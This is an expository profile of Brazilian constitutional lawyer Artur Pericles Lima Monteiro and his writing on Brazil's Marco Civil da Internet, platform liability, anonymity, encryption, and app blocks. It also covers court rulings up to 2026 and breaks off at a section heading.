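# Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro on platform and AI governance in Brazil

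## His career and the Brazilian internet law he writes about

Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro is a Brazilian constitutional lawyer who studies how courts, governments and companies control what people can say, and keep private, online. He has written on anonymity, encryption and content moderation, the rules and procedures platforms use to remove, restrict, label or leave up users' posts. He has published much less on artificial intelligence, although he has worked in a university programme on the subject. Much of his writing on platforms centres on Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965 of 2014, or the Marco Civil), which sets users' rights and determines when an online service must pay for harm caused by a user's post.

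### From São Paulo to Yale

Monteiro holds an LLB, an MSc and a doctorate in law from the University of São Paulo, with a doctoral dissertation on encryption and the right to privacy. He also practised privacy and data protection law in Brazil. These details come from his short biography on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

From 2020 to 2022 he ran the work on freedom of expression at InternetLab, a non-profit research centre in São Paulo that studies law and technology with a focus on public policy. The centre's staff lists name him as head of the Freedom of Expression area in 2020 (InternetLab, 2022), its coordinator in 2021 (InternetLab, 2023) and its research coordinator in 2022 (InternetLab, 2024). Each list covers everyone who took part in that year's activities, and two of them show a second person in the same post, Thiago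 Oliva in 2020 and Iná Jost in 2022. Monteiro probably took over from Oliva during 2020 and handed over to Jost during 2022. The report on 2022 mentions staff changes in the area, and its credits list Jost, not Monteiro, among the heads of research.

InternetLab takes money from some of the companies whose regulation it studies. Google was an institutional funder in 2021 and 2022. Facebook funded projects in 2021, and Meta, Twitter and WhatsApp did so in 2022. The private sector supplied only 10.33% of the centre's funding in 2021 and 11.54% in 2022, and foundations supplied most of the rest. The centre's policy bars grants that could reasonably appear to favour private interests over the public interest. The corporate funding doesn't show whether Monteiro's arguments are right, but it is relevant because in 2021 he and his colleagues defended content moderation against a government plan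 to forbid much of it.

He was also a member of the Content Governance Initiative of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers to the company. He helped revise the Santa Clara Principles, a civil-society statement of what platforms owe to users whose posts they remove, such as notice and a chance to appeal. He has been a country analyst for *Freedom on the Net*, a regular report on internet freedom around the world by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. These roles are evidence of his standing in the field, but not that Twitter or anyone else adopted his views.

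By the time of the Knight biography he had moved to Yale. At the Jackson School of Global Affairs he was a lecturer and the Schmidt Visiting Scholar in a programme called Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power. At Yale Law School he was a resident fellow of the Information Society Project, a centre for research on law and technology. These titles may be out of date, because the biography was written before spring 2024, when he was due to teach a course on AI law. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), a paper on encryption, lists the Jackson School and Yale Law School as his affiliations but gives no job title. He was still attached to Yale in early 2026, but his exact post is unclear.

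### Notice and takedown before 2014

Until 2014, Brazil had no statute devoted to the internet. When someone sued a website over a user's post, judges had to rely on general law, and they did not all reach the same answer. Some applied a strict form of liability that lawyers often traced to Brazilian tort law. More commonly, courts followed notice and takedown, under which a service became liable if it received a complaint about a post and left the post up. The complaint could come directly from the person concerned, without a judge reviewing it first.

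In June 2012 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, added a deadline to this rule. The court held that a service was not liable for other people's posts if it removed the text or image within 24 hours of a notice that the material was unlawful. A service that missed the deadline was jointly liable with the author, so the victim could pursue the company as well.

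Monteiro restated the case against this rule in *Armadilhas e caminhos na regulação da moderação de conteúdo* ("Traps and paths in the regulation of content moderation"), a report he wrote at InternetLab with Francisco Brito Cruz, Juliana Fonteles da Silveira and Mariana Valente. Monteiro, Cruz and colleagues (2021) explain that the service has a reason to delete a post whether or not the complaint has merit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company thinks a complaint has a one-in-five chance of winning in court, and that a loss would cost 10,000 reais. Leaving the post up then has an expected cost of 2,000 reais. A single post earns the company almost nothing, so it does better to delete, even though it believes the post is probably lawful.

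According to the InternetLab report, two other factors made the problem worse in Brazil. The country lacked strong legal standards on freedom of expression, so a service that wanted to defend a user's post had little to rely on. People and organisations with more resources were also better placed to send notices, so they benefited most from the pressure to delete. All of this is reasoning about incentives, which can't replace a count of the lawful posts that services took down. But it motivated the reformers and explains the shape of the law they wrote.

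### The making of the Marco Civil

The Ministry of Justice held a public consultation on the bill online over several years, gathering comments from academics and numerous civil society organisations. Guidelines from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a body that brings together government, companies, researchers and civil society, shaped the work. An early draft contained notice and takedown, a milder rule than the strict liability some judges had applied. The court-order requirement was added in the second round of the consultation, before the bill went to Congress, as Monteiro recounts in *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on disinformation.

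Once in Congress, the bill faced powerful opposition from telecommunications companies, broadcasters, copyright holders and law enforcement officials. It gained new momentum when documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showed that American agencies had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, and it became law in 2014.

Monteiro's two accounts of this history differ in emphasis. The 2021 report, which he and his co-authors wrote to influence a live dispute, presents the consultation as a model, arguing that open participation produced a broad and balanced consensus and that any later regulation of the internet should follow the same process. The 2025 chapter pays more attention to the political bargaining. Copyright holders lobbied so hard that the bill stalled, and its supporters got it moving again by excluding copyright from the general rule on liability. Both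 accounts can be true, since the consultation supplied the law's central idea and much of its legitimacy, while the gaps in the law's coverage are partly due to who had the power to block a vote.

The Marco Civil is legally an ordinary statute, with no special protection against amendment, though admirers call it Brazil's internet bill of rights. Its standing is political. Because so many groups helped shape it, proposals to change it tend to raise worries about upsetting a settlement that works.

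### Article 19 and its exceptions

That settlement is in Article 19, which as enacted made a service liable for harm from a user's post only if the service disobeyed a specific court order to make the post unavailable. The rule covered "internet application providers", a category that runs from small blogs to the largest social networks. The provider had to comply within the scope and technical limits of its service. The order had to identify the material clearly and specifically, and the Superior Court of Justice read this to require the person suing to supply the post's URL.

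The protection applied only to civil liability, meaning claims for compensation, and did not affect criminal law. Disobeying a court order is a crime in Brazil, punishable by up to six months in prison, though prosecutors rarely bring charges over removal orders. Child protection law has a separate notice-and-takedown rule for sexual abuse material.

Article 19 also did not set out when a service may remove a post on its own initiative. Its drafters worried that courts would push companies to delete too much, and content moderation itself was not one of their main concerns. Under the interpretation that long prevailed, which Monteiro and his co-authors defend, a service could still enforce its own rules without a court order. President Jair Bolsonaro's government took the opposite view in 2021.

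The Marco Civil made exceptions for two kinds of material. Article 21 keeps the old notice-and-takedown mechanism for intimate images published without the consent of the person in them. The victim, or someone the victim has authorised, sends a notice that identifies the material, and the service becomes liable if it does not act diligently to make it unavailable. The objection to notice and takedown is weaker here because a company judging a complaint about an intimate image seldom has to work out whether somebody's statement is true.

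The other exception, in Article 31, covers copyright, and its drafters meant it to be temporary. Brazil was debating a reform of its copyright law at the time, so the Marco Civil left copyright claims over users' posts to the Copyright Act of 1998 until the reform passed, which never happened. The 1998 act is unclear about online services, and courts have not settled the question, though they have leaned towards notice and takedown, as in the United States and Europe.

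An imaginary case shows how much the change of rule matters. A dentist in Recife finds a social network post in which a former patient writes that she treated him while drunk. She complains to the company that this is a lie.

Under the 2012 rule, the dentist's complaint starts the 24-hour period. Nobody at the company can find out in a day whether she had been drinking. If the post stays up and a court later finds it defamatory, the company owes damages together with the patient. Deleting the post removes that risk, so the company deletes it. This gives the dentist quick relief if the accusation is false. But if it is true, other patients lose a warning, and the man who wrote the post must persuade the company to restore it or go to court.

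Under Article 19, the same complaint does not make the company liable. The company may still remove the post if the post breaks the network's own rules. If the company leaves it up, the dentist has to sue and give the URL. If a judge orders removal after four months and the company obeys, it owes her nothing for those months, although the patient may owe her compensation. If the company ignores the order, it becomes liable too. If somebody has meanwhile copied the accusation to another page, she has to identify that URL as well.

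Whether Article 19 applies depends on what the patient posted. If he had published an intimate video of the dentist, her own notice would have been enough under Article 21. If he had copied photographs she had taken for her website, Article 31 and the unsettled case law on copyright would apply.

Under Article 19, the dentist in this example has to go to court and live with the accusation until the judge rules. Under the old rule, the patient bore the consequences of a wrong decision. Much of the debate in Brazil since then has been about which of them the law should protect first.

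Two courts have been central to that argument. The Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), Brazil's highest court, decides constitutional challenges to statutes. In June 2025 it ruled on one such challenge and struck down part of Article 19, a decision that the law and policy journal Just Security calls a landmark. The Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral) runs the country's elections, issues rules for them and judges election disputes.

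### Three kinds of work

Monteiro's writing falls into three kinds, and a reader has to judge each differently. His constitutional theory is about what a right protects and what follows from it. *Security Is Not Enough*, for example, argues that understanding privacy only as security cannot fully explain what is at stake when governments seek access to encrypted data. He has also written on the constitutional status of anonymity. The strength of this work depends on its reasoning and on how well it fits the constitution and the cases.

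He also uses statutes, judgments and administrative files to reconstruct what legislators, judges and officials have done. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* is the main example. Readers can check such work against the documents only where the authorities have made them public.

The third kind is policy advice, some of which he has written with colleagues at InternetLab. In a 2021 report, they recommend a procedural approach to content moderation, in which the law regulates how platforms make decisions, chiefly through transparency and a right of appeal, but does not dictate which lawful posts they keep or remove. Such advice depends partly on predicting how companies and governments would behave under rules that do not yet exist, so neither legal reasoning nor an accurate record of the past is enough to prove it right.

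## Constitutional arguments on anonymity, encryption and the blocking of apps

Article 5, IV of the Brazilian constitution says that people may freely express their thoughts, "but anonymity is forbidden". Every Brazilian constitution since the end of the monarchy has banned anonymity, except the one the military regime adopted in 1967 and rewrote in 1969. Most constitutional scholars take the ban to mean that speakers must be identifiable, so that anyone they harm can sue them.

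In his master's dissertation, *Online anonymity in Brazil*, Monteiro (2017) calls this reading the identification paradigm. José Afonso da Silva, a leading constitutional scholar, defends it by describing identification as a burden that comes with the freedom to speak. In August 2014 a judge in the state of Espírito Santo relied directly on the clause when he ordered Apple, Google and Microsoft to remove Secret, an app for posting without a visible name, from their stores and delete it from phones that already had it. An appeal court overturned the order in 2015 because the app appeared to keep users' IP addresses, which identify their internet connections.

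Some Brazilian lawyers argued that a user whose IP address can be traced to a person is pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Monteiro thinks this concedes too much, because it accepts that the constitution requires every speaker to be traceable. Under that reading, a service that kept no records would still be illegal.

### Testing the ban against Brazilian practice

Monteiro takes his method from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin held that a good interpretation of a legal rule must fit the community's existing practices and give the best justification for them.

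The identification paradigm seems to come from the Press Act of 1967, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2009. Even that Act did not require everyone to identify themselves. When a newspaper published an unsigned article, the Act treated an editor or manager as its author. Monteiro argues that this worked because there were few publishers and each chose what to print. Nobody could run such a system for everything people write, and a name on a note proves little unless somebody checks it.

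Brazilian law also protects anonymity in several places. Voters cast secret ballots, and journalists may conceal their sources. Jurors vote in secret, and the court stops counting once four of the seven agree, which makes it harder to work out how each juror voted.

Anonymous tips to the police matter most to Monteiro's argument, because the constitution's text doesn't exempt them from its ban on anonymity. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted, by ten votes to one, that police may make preliminary inquiries after such a tip, although the tip alone can't justify a formal investigation. A false accusation can put an innocent person on trial, so the case for identifying the speaker is about as strong here as anywhere. Monteiro admits that each of these practices has its own justification and that together they don't establish a general right to anonymity. They do show that the ban has limits,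 and finding them requires asking what free expression is for.

### Why dignity protects a speaker without a name

In Monteiro's view, two familiar justifications for free speech fail. The first is that free debate leads to the truth, but false beliefs often survive debate, and this theory gives no reason to protect a novel. The second is that citizens need free speech to govern themselves. This explains why a government may not censor its critics in secret, but not why a majority may not openly vote for censorship.

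Monteiro prefers Dworkin's account, which rests on dignity. Dworkin holds that everyone's life matters equally and that each person is responsible for deciding what would make their own life good. On this account, a government that silences people, or restricts what they say because the majority thinks their way of life is worthless, loses its moral claim to their obedience.

Monteiro connects dignity to anonymity through *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 US Supreme Court case. Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court ruled in her favour, partly because leaving out one's name is a choice about what to publish, like any other omission. Monteiro compares anonymous expression to a piano audition behind a screen. The pianist plays the same notes as on stage, but the performance is different because the audience can't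 see her. In the same way, keeping an anonymous public diary is a different act from keeping a signed one, and a state that requires names dictates how people express themselves.

Monteiro's main opponent is the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who argues that readers often need to know who is speaking in order to judge a claim. Barendt would protect anonymity only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks, as with whistle-blowers. He also doubts that people can develop as individuals by talking to an audience that doesn't know who they are. Monteiro largely concedes the argument about judging claims, accepting that if speech matters only for its results, a legislature could reasonably decide that identifying speakers does more good than harm. He disputes the argument about personal development by citing online diaries and mental health forums on Reddit, where people confide in strangers and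 get support.

Those examples answer Barendt's doubt about personal development well. But because of the earlier concession, the rest of the argument works only for readers who accept that dignity matters more than results. A defender of the identification paradigm can also appeal to dignity, since the state owes protection to people defamed by anonymous posts. Monteiro accepts that duty but disagrees with such defenders over whether the state may require everyone to be identifiable in advance or must wait until it has a reason to identify a particular person.

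The wording of the constitution is a harder problem for him, because the ban on anonymity has little effect under his interpretation. He accepts that anonymity can justify a heavier penalty when someone uses it to break the law, and that publishers may be held responsible for unsigned material. But legislators could probably adopt both rules without a constitutional clause on anonymity.

### Tools, platforms and posts

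Reading a website anonymously doesn't express anything, so Monteiro defends readers' anonymity through the right to privacy. He objects that mass surveillance treats every citizen as a suspect, which he considers wrong even if it stays secret and no official abuses it. This objection doesn't apply to searching one person based on evidence against that person. Privacy scholars often argue instead that people who feel watched stop exploring unpopular ideas, but he finds this too weak because surveillance that nobody discovers would not discourage anyone.

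People may therefore use anonymity tools such as Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another company's server. Platforms that don't ask for names are lawful too. When an anonymous post injures someone, the victim can ask a court to remove it or identify the author, but must first give evidence of harm.

Courts have not always required evidence of illegality before identifying anonymous speakers. When João Doria was mayor of São Paulo, he sued over a Facebook event that mocked his policy on a popular festival. The judge wasn't persuaded that the event was illegal, but cited the anonymity clause and ordered that the organisers be identified. Monteiro suggests a procedure that would let anonymous speakers defend themselves before being identified. The platform would pass the court summons on to the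 author, who could then fight the case under a pseudonym while the court kept their real name under seal.

His treatment of data retention is less convincing. The Marco Civil requires internet access companies to keep connection records for a year and commercial platforms to keep access records for six months. Monteiro defends these rules, arguing that officials need a court order to see the records, that no single company holds all of them, and that anyone who wants to avoid them can use Tor or a VPN. But the rules cover everybody, including people not suspected of anything, which is very close to what he condemns elsewhere. Tor is also little help to people who don't know how to use it, and Monteiro himself notes that a reputable VPN, at about $10 a month, would be too expensive for most Brazilians.

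### Encryption and the WhatsApp blocks

By the time Monteiro wrote his doctorate on encryption, Brazilian judges had already had a series of disputes with WhatsApp over the subject. In criminal investigations, they ordered the company to hand over users' messages or other data. When it didn't, they blocked the app nationwide, in December 2015 and again in May and July 2016. The judge in the July case demanded that the company intercept messages as people sent them. Higher courts lifted each block within about a day, and the Supreme Court suspended the last one. Police also held a Facebook vice president for about 24 hours in 2016 because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced data a court sought.

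WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the phones in the conversation hold the keys to unscramble it. The company's servers relay only the scrambled text. WhatsApp therefore couldn't retrieve the content of past messages from those servers, however much a judge fined it. The company could still supply some account records, and it could in principle rewrite the app to capture future messages, but such a change would build a weakness into software that millions of innocent people also used.

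The argument of the 2017 dissertation has mixed implications for these orders. Under it, a judge with evidence against one suspect may order a search of that person's communications, but an order to weaken the app for everyone looks much more like the general surveillance Monteiro rejects. However, he denies that anyone has a right to a particular technical design for the internet. His theory therefore supports a right to use encryption more readily than a rule that WhatsApp must be free to keep it.

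The Supreme Court has two cases on the blocking of messaging apps. ADPF 403 is about whether judges may block them, and ADI 5527 challenges the provisions of the Marco Civil that judges used to do it. The court began judging the cases together in May 2020. Justice Edson Fachin, the rapporteur (the justice who prepares a case and votes first) in ADPF 403, voted to prohibit orders that demand access to end-to-end encrypted messages or weaken the encryption. Justice Rosa Weber voted to allow blocking only when a company violates its users' privacy, and against punishing a company for refusing to weaken its own protections. *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?* places her opinion in ADPF 403, but she was the rapporteur in ADI 5527. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time. The chapter, published in January 2025, describes both cases as pending.

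### Telegram, X and the reach of Brazilian law

Weber's vote also bears on how far the Marco Civil applies to foreign companies. Article 11 requires anyone who processes data in Brazil to comply with Brazilian law and respect users' privacy. It covers foreign companies that offer services to the Brazilian public or belong to a group with a business in the country. The penalties in Article 12 include suspending or banning the activities that Article 11 covers.

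*The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* describes two interpretations of when a judge can block an app. Under the broad one, a foreign company must obey all Brazilian law, and a judge can block it for ignoring any court order. Under the narrow one, which Weber adopted, blocking is a penalty for violating users' privacy rights. WhatsApp then couldn't be blocked, since the complaint against it was that investigators couldn't read its users' messages.

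Moraes took the broad view in March 2022. He had ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to disable the accounts of supporters of President Bolsonaro under investigation, and to provide data about them. The court wrote to the company's public email addresses and served a Brazilian firm that handled its intellectual property, but got no reply. On 17 March he gave internet providers and app stores five days to block the app, and threatened a daily fine of 100,000 reais for people who got around the block. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, apologised the next day and blamed a problem with emails. After the company appointed a representative in Brazil and carried out the outstanding orders, Moraes withdrew the block before anyone had put it into effect.

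X, formerly Twitter, did go offline when Moraes blocked it nationwide on 30 August 2024. The company had announced that it would not obey orders to take down accounts, closed its Brazilian offices and then failed to appoint a representative as he had directed. He based the duty to have a representative on Civil Code rules about foreign companies operating in Brazil, which he had not used against Telegram. X returned that October after complying.

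Monteiro's chapter points out that this reasoning has no obvious limit. Taken literally, it would require a representative from every online service that Brazilians can use. Moraes's first version of the order also banned VPNs altogether. He soon dropped that ban but kept a fine for anyone who used X, even though court orders normally bind only the parties to a case.

The court still has a good case. Telegram had ignored gentler methods, including letters from the German government, and it answered Brazil within a day of the blocking order. Fines are a weak threat against a company with no staff or money in the country. If judges could never block a service, a foreign platform could choose which Brazilian orders to obey. This is a strong reason for Brazil to give judges the power to block services, but it doesn't show that the Marco Civil or the Civil Code already grants it. It is also a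 poor reason for fining ordinary users, who were not responsible for the company's refusal.

### How people behave under their real names

One popular argument for identification is that people lie less and behave better when others know who they are. US Justice Antonin Scalia made it in his dissent in *McIntyre*, and the American law professor Nathaniel Persily has made a similar argument about social media. Monteiro says relatively little about this argument in his dissertation, but in 2023 he set out to answer it. He considered only names that other users can see, and left aside whether the police can trace an account. His answer therefore doesn't address the concern of Brazilians who want identification mainly so that victims can sue.

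Monteiro argues that being identified by name has different consequences online. Someone who makes a bad joke in a café embarrasses himself in front of a few strangers. If he posts it under his full name, his parents and his boss may see it, and anyone can find it years later. The effects of anonymity also vary. Experiments in social psychology suggest that anonymous members of a group often follow its norms more closely, which can be good or bad depending on the norms. Reddit and the message board 4chan both let people post without a real name, but many Reddit communities enforce detailed rules, while 4chan hardly moderates and some of its boards approve of abuse.

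The evidence on newspaper comments is mixed. A 2014 comparison of 11 newspapers found that 53% of anonymous comments were uncivil, against 28.7% of comments by named users, but the newspapers may have had different readers and moderators. Knustad and Johansson compared *The New York Times* with *The Washington Post* and found at most a small link between anonymity and toxic comments. The difference between the two papers was much bigger. In Brazil, a study of comments from 2016 found no significant difference in incivility between newspapers' own sites and their Facebook pages, where users are supposed to give their real names, but it found more intolerance on Facebook. These results support Monteiro's claim that real names have no fixed effect, although they don't rule out a modest benefit from requiring them.

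He goes further and argues that real names can help falsehoods spread when politics is bitterly divided. Posts that express moral outrage are shared more. In one analysis of more than 500,000 tweets, each additional word of moral and emotional language raised sharing by about 20%. People who attack the other side win approval from their own, and a real name lets them turn that approval into job offers or media appearances. They may therefore share a story that suits their side without caring much whether it is true.

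Each step is plausible, but the conclusion about real names is an inference from separate studies. On a German petition site, named users wrote more aggressive comments than anonymous ones. That comparison can't show how the anonymous users would have behaved if the site had forced them to give their names. In an American experiment, researchers recruited 1,200 Democrats and Republicans and paired them with opponents for conversations under pseudonyms. Many had less hostile views of the other party afterward. Without similar conversations under real names, it is hard to know how much of the change came from anonymity and how much from talking with an opponent.

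Better experiments could settle that question, and Monteiro would have to revise this argument if they found that real names greatly reduce lying and abuse. The defence of anonymous speech in his dissertation would be less affected, because it doesn't assume that anonymous people behave well. It concerns whether the state may demand a name from everyone, which an experiment on behaviour can't decide.

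## What laws and official records show about state power over platforms

Justice Moraes relied on the Civil Code, not the Marco Civil, when he required X to have a Brazilian representative. Monteiro sees this as part of a wider pattern in which other areas of law take over questions the Marco Civil used to settle. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* argues that the Marco Civil can lose its force in this way without being repealed.

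Article 19 as enacted limited only platforms' civil liability for users' posts. An electoral court can therefore fine a platform, or a ministry can open a consumer case against it, and claim that this does not conflict with Article 19. Monteiro documents this pattern using resolutions, court orders and the government's replies to requests for records.

### The Electoral Court's emergency powers

For some years after 2014, electoral courts held platforms liable when they ignored a complaint from a candidate or party. By 2017, electoral law had adopted the Marco Civil's rule, which bases liability on ignoring a court order. Ten days before the presidential runoff of October 2022, the Electoral Court issued Resolution 23.714. Moraes, who had become the court's president in August, cited a 47% rise in disinformation reports to platforms in the 12 days after the first round.

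The resolution gave platforms two hours to obey a removal order from the court, down from the usual 24. Platforms that disobeyed could face a fine of up to 150,000 reais, more than 100 times the minimum wage. The same rules covered whole accounts that persistently published "false or decontextualized information". The court's president could order removals on his own initiative if the content was identical to something the court had already ruled illegal. He could also suspend a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed.

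The resolution technically complied with Article 19 because a judge still ordered each removal. But Article 19 was designed for cases in which someone complains and a judge decides between that person and the platform. Under the resolution, the court's own staff could look for posts and its president could rule on them without hearing from anyone else.

A few case files that remained public show how this worked. Shortly before the runoff, a court unit that monitored social media listed more than 200 links on seven platforms. It grouped them by "narratives", such as unspecified claims of fraud, and noted how much attention each post had received. Moraes ordered 135 of them removed, choosing posts with more than 500 engagements or from users with more than 5,000 followers. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* infers that he read "identical" loosely, so that posts did not need to share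 a video, image or text with the earlier case, and perhaps not even the same allegation. In another file, the unit did tie the posts to two specific rulings by the full court.

The clearest mistake came after the vote, when Bolsonaro's supporters blocked highways to stop Lula from taking office. Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, praised the truck drivers online, and the court blocked her accounts. It then blocked dozens of others for sharing similar content in support of her. But at least two of them had shared her posts to criticise her, and one had announced his vote for Lula in his display name. The court took three months to unblock these accounts.

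An error rate can't be calculated from these cases. Monteiro found at least four orders that cited the resolution, but the court had sealed most of the records, and the orders in the open files may be better or worse than the rest. A year after the election, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that the court had refused to give the press even general enforcement figures. Secrecy can protect people under investigation, but publishing the total number of orders would not identify anyone.

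The prosecutor-general challenged the resolution, and the Supreme Court refused by nine votes to two to suspend it. The majority stressed deference to the Electoral Court and the danger of electoral disinformation. Monteiro couldn't tell how long the resolution would last, since it had first seemed to apply only to 2022. *Direito eleitoral digital e provas digitais*, a set of 2026 course slides from the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT), still lists the resolution among the governing rules.

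The Electoral Court went further before the 2024 municipal elections. One article of its new rules seems to restore notice and takedown for certain categories of content, although some argue that it still requires a court order. Another creates a duty of care, which legally requires platforms to take reasonable steps against notoriously false or decontextualised claims that could compromise an election. Courts judge compliance by a platform's overall conduct. Platforms must at least adapt their content policies, assess and reduce risks, and publish transparency reports.

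Some companies avoided the 2024 rules' requirement to keep a public archive of political ads by banning such ads in Brazil. A presentation on the Brazilian Senate's website cites research from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and describes the bans as ineffective. The court changed its rules again for the 2026 general election. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, found both important advances and problems in the new version.

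### Consumer law after the school attacks

Consumer law applies all year, unlike electoral rules, which matter mostly around elections. Brazil's Consumer Protection Code of 1990 treats customers as the weaker party in dealings with companies, and courts apply it to free services too. Judges often rely on it when users sue over deleted posts or accounts.

Prosecutors can also bring class actions under the code. In November 2021 a federal prosecutor began investigating six platforms over misinformation and online violence. The prosecutor's theory was that platforms violate their users' rights to safety and accurate information if they do too little about these problems. Article 19 would not protect the company, because the claim concerns its own failure rather than a user's post. No court had tested this theory when Monteiro wrote.

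The government used the same code in April 2023, after a series of attacks on schools. Flávio Dino, then justice minister and now a Supreme Court justice, announced an order imposing a "general duty of safety and care" on social media platforms. The ministry's consumer department could open proceedings against them and demand reports on the risks their services created. In "extraordinary circumstances" the ministry could tell them to adopt crisis measures. The order also provided for a database of illegal material, with digital fingerprints to help platforms find copies.

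Critics feared that the government could now order removals without a judge. Opposition members of Congress proposed cancelling the order, arguing that it exceeded the ministry's powers, and the prosecutor who was investigating the platforms also criticised the order. *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?* adds that consumer agencies often lack independence. The president can dismiss the head of the federal agency at will.

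Almost a year later, the government had published no report on its use of the order. In reply to an access-to-information request, it said that it had opened proceedings against Meta, Google, Twitter, Telegram, Kwai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also said that it had asked companies to remove "hundreds" of posts, accounts and channels, had given them a list of hashtags and images to filter automatically, and had not built the database. But it withheld the companies' risk reports, the case documents and details of the information it had requested from them.

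The public knows that the ministry asked for hundreds of removals, but can't check whether the posts threatened anyone or whether the companies felt free to refuse. Monteiro's method can show what powers an authority has claimed and that it has used some of them. Establishing how often the authority was wrong, or whether the removals prevented any violence, would require the files.

### The fake news bill

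Congress could have settled these questions in a single statute. The Senate passed Bill 2630/2020, known as the fake news bill, in July 2020, during a wave of false claims about Covid-19. At one stage the bill would have made disinformation illegal and forced messaging apps to make messages traceable. A draft from late 2021 dealt mostly with transparency, self-regulation and fair procedures for users whose posts a platform removes.

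The April 2023 draft appeared only days before a planned vote. It kept many of the procedural rules and replaced traceability with a procedure for preserving data. But platforms would also become liable for harm from advertisements, and for harm that followed when they neglected a duty of care during a "crisis protocol".

The duty of care covered content that "may constitute" various crimes, including terrorism, racial discrimination, crimes against children and crimes against the democratic order. The draft also mentioned violence against women and breaches of public health law. Monteiro objects that a social media post often doesn't show whether all the elements of a crime are present. For example, "let's take back Congress" could be a call to vote or to invade the building. A moderator who sees only the post has little evidence of which was meant, and the words "may constitute" make deletion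 the safer choice.

Under the draft law, a crisis protocol could begin when a platform's services created imminent risks, or when the platform had neglected such risks or responded to them too weakly. It would last 30 days and could be extended for as long as the risks persisted. The platform would get a list of "relevant aspects" to address, but would apparently have to work out the measures itself. A platform that broke the law could be fined 50 million reais per infringement and temporarily suspended from Brazil. The draft named no regulator, so the president could have given these powers to any department of the executive.

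Google argued in a blog post that the bill would give a government body broad powers over what Brazilians see online, and promoted the post just below the search box on its Brazilian home page. Telegram wrote to its users about "censorship powers". These complaints had some basis, because the bill lacked a regulator. But both companies were using their control of a popular service to campaign against a bill that would apply to them, which ordinary opponents could not do.

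Moraes responded in May 2023 with orders that nobody had requested. He told Google to take down its post. He also told Meta and Spotify to remove advertisements and texts that called the proposal "the censorship bill", or pay 150,000 reais an hour. Telegram had to delete its message and send users a statement he had written, which accused the company of "patent and illicit disinformation". If it refused, it faced a 72-hour ban and an initial fine of 500,000 reais. All the companies complied. At the prosecutor-general's request, Moraes also opened a criminal inquiry into Google and Telegram executives.

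These orders are among the chapter's best evidence of judicial power because their contents are known. They restricted one side's arguments about a bill while Congress was debating it, which is hard to justify even if the companies exaggerated.

The fake news bill never came to a vote in the lower house. Government leaders tried to move its rules on paying news organisations into a copyright bill, which then stalled over what streaming services owe artists. By September 2025 the fake news bill had been "put aside", according to James Görgen, a government adviser, on a podcast from the law and policy site Lawfare (DiResta, Martins and colleagues, 2025, *Sanctions, Speech, and Sovereignty in Brazil*).

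### The Supreme Court rewrites Article 19

By then the Supreme Court had acted on its own. On 26 June 2025 it held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 is partly unconstitutional because it gives too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Justices Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes the two disputes behind the ruling. In one, somebody used a fake Facebook profile to insult people. In the other, members of a group on Orkut, a defunct social network, called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable".

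The court set rules that apply until Congress passes a new law. It then received 13 motions for clarification and finished deciding them on 17 June 2026. The justices closed the case unanimously, as Coutinho (2026) reports in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, though some dissented on particular points.

| Content or service | Rule from June 2025 | Change in June 2026 |
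|---|---|---|
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | The service is liable only if it disobeys a court order | The rule also covers civil wrongs against honour |
| Private messages, email and closed video meetings | The service is liable only if it disobeys a court order | For email, the rule covers only personal communications; other services that don't interfere with the flow of content join the list |
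| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and fake accounts | The service is liable if it fails to act after a notice | The service shares liability with the author, but escapes it for unlawful content if a careful review left reasonable doubt |
| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution | The court presumes liability, even without a notice, unless the service acted diligently and in reasonable time | The court presumes fault, and the service can rebut this |
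| Mass circulation of listed serious crimes | The service has a duty of care and is liable for systemic failure | The service or the author can ask a judge to stop a removal in advance |

The list of serious crimes includes attacks on democracy, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, discriminatory incitement, crimes against women, sexual crimes against children and human trafficking. A single illegal post does not prove systemic failure, but the service can still become liable for that post after being notified.

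The dentist in the earlier example would still need a court order, because the patient's post attacks her honour. But once a judge has found the accusation unlawful, social networks must remove identical copies after a simple notice. If somebody set up a fake profile in her name, a notice would be enough from the start.

For most other content, the ruling revives the incentive to delete that the Marco Civil's drafters wanted to remove. The exception for reasonable doubt, which Dino voted against, weakens that incentive because a company can now keep a disputed post without having to predict how a judge will rule. But cautious companies will often still delete, because deletion is quick, while keeping a post requires them to review it and keep proof of the review. Where the duty of care applies, they also owe the author no compensation for a deletion, even if a court later restores the post.

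The court also left important details open. Its final text sets no detailed requirements for a valid notice and no deadline for acting on one, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's analysis, *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*. Toffoli records in *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* that three justices tried and failed to add a stricter test to the duty of care, requiring strict correspondence to a criminal offence or manifest unlawfulness.

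### What Monteiro expected

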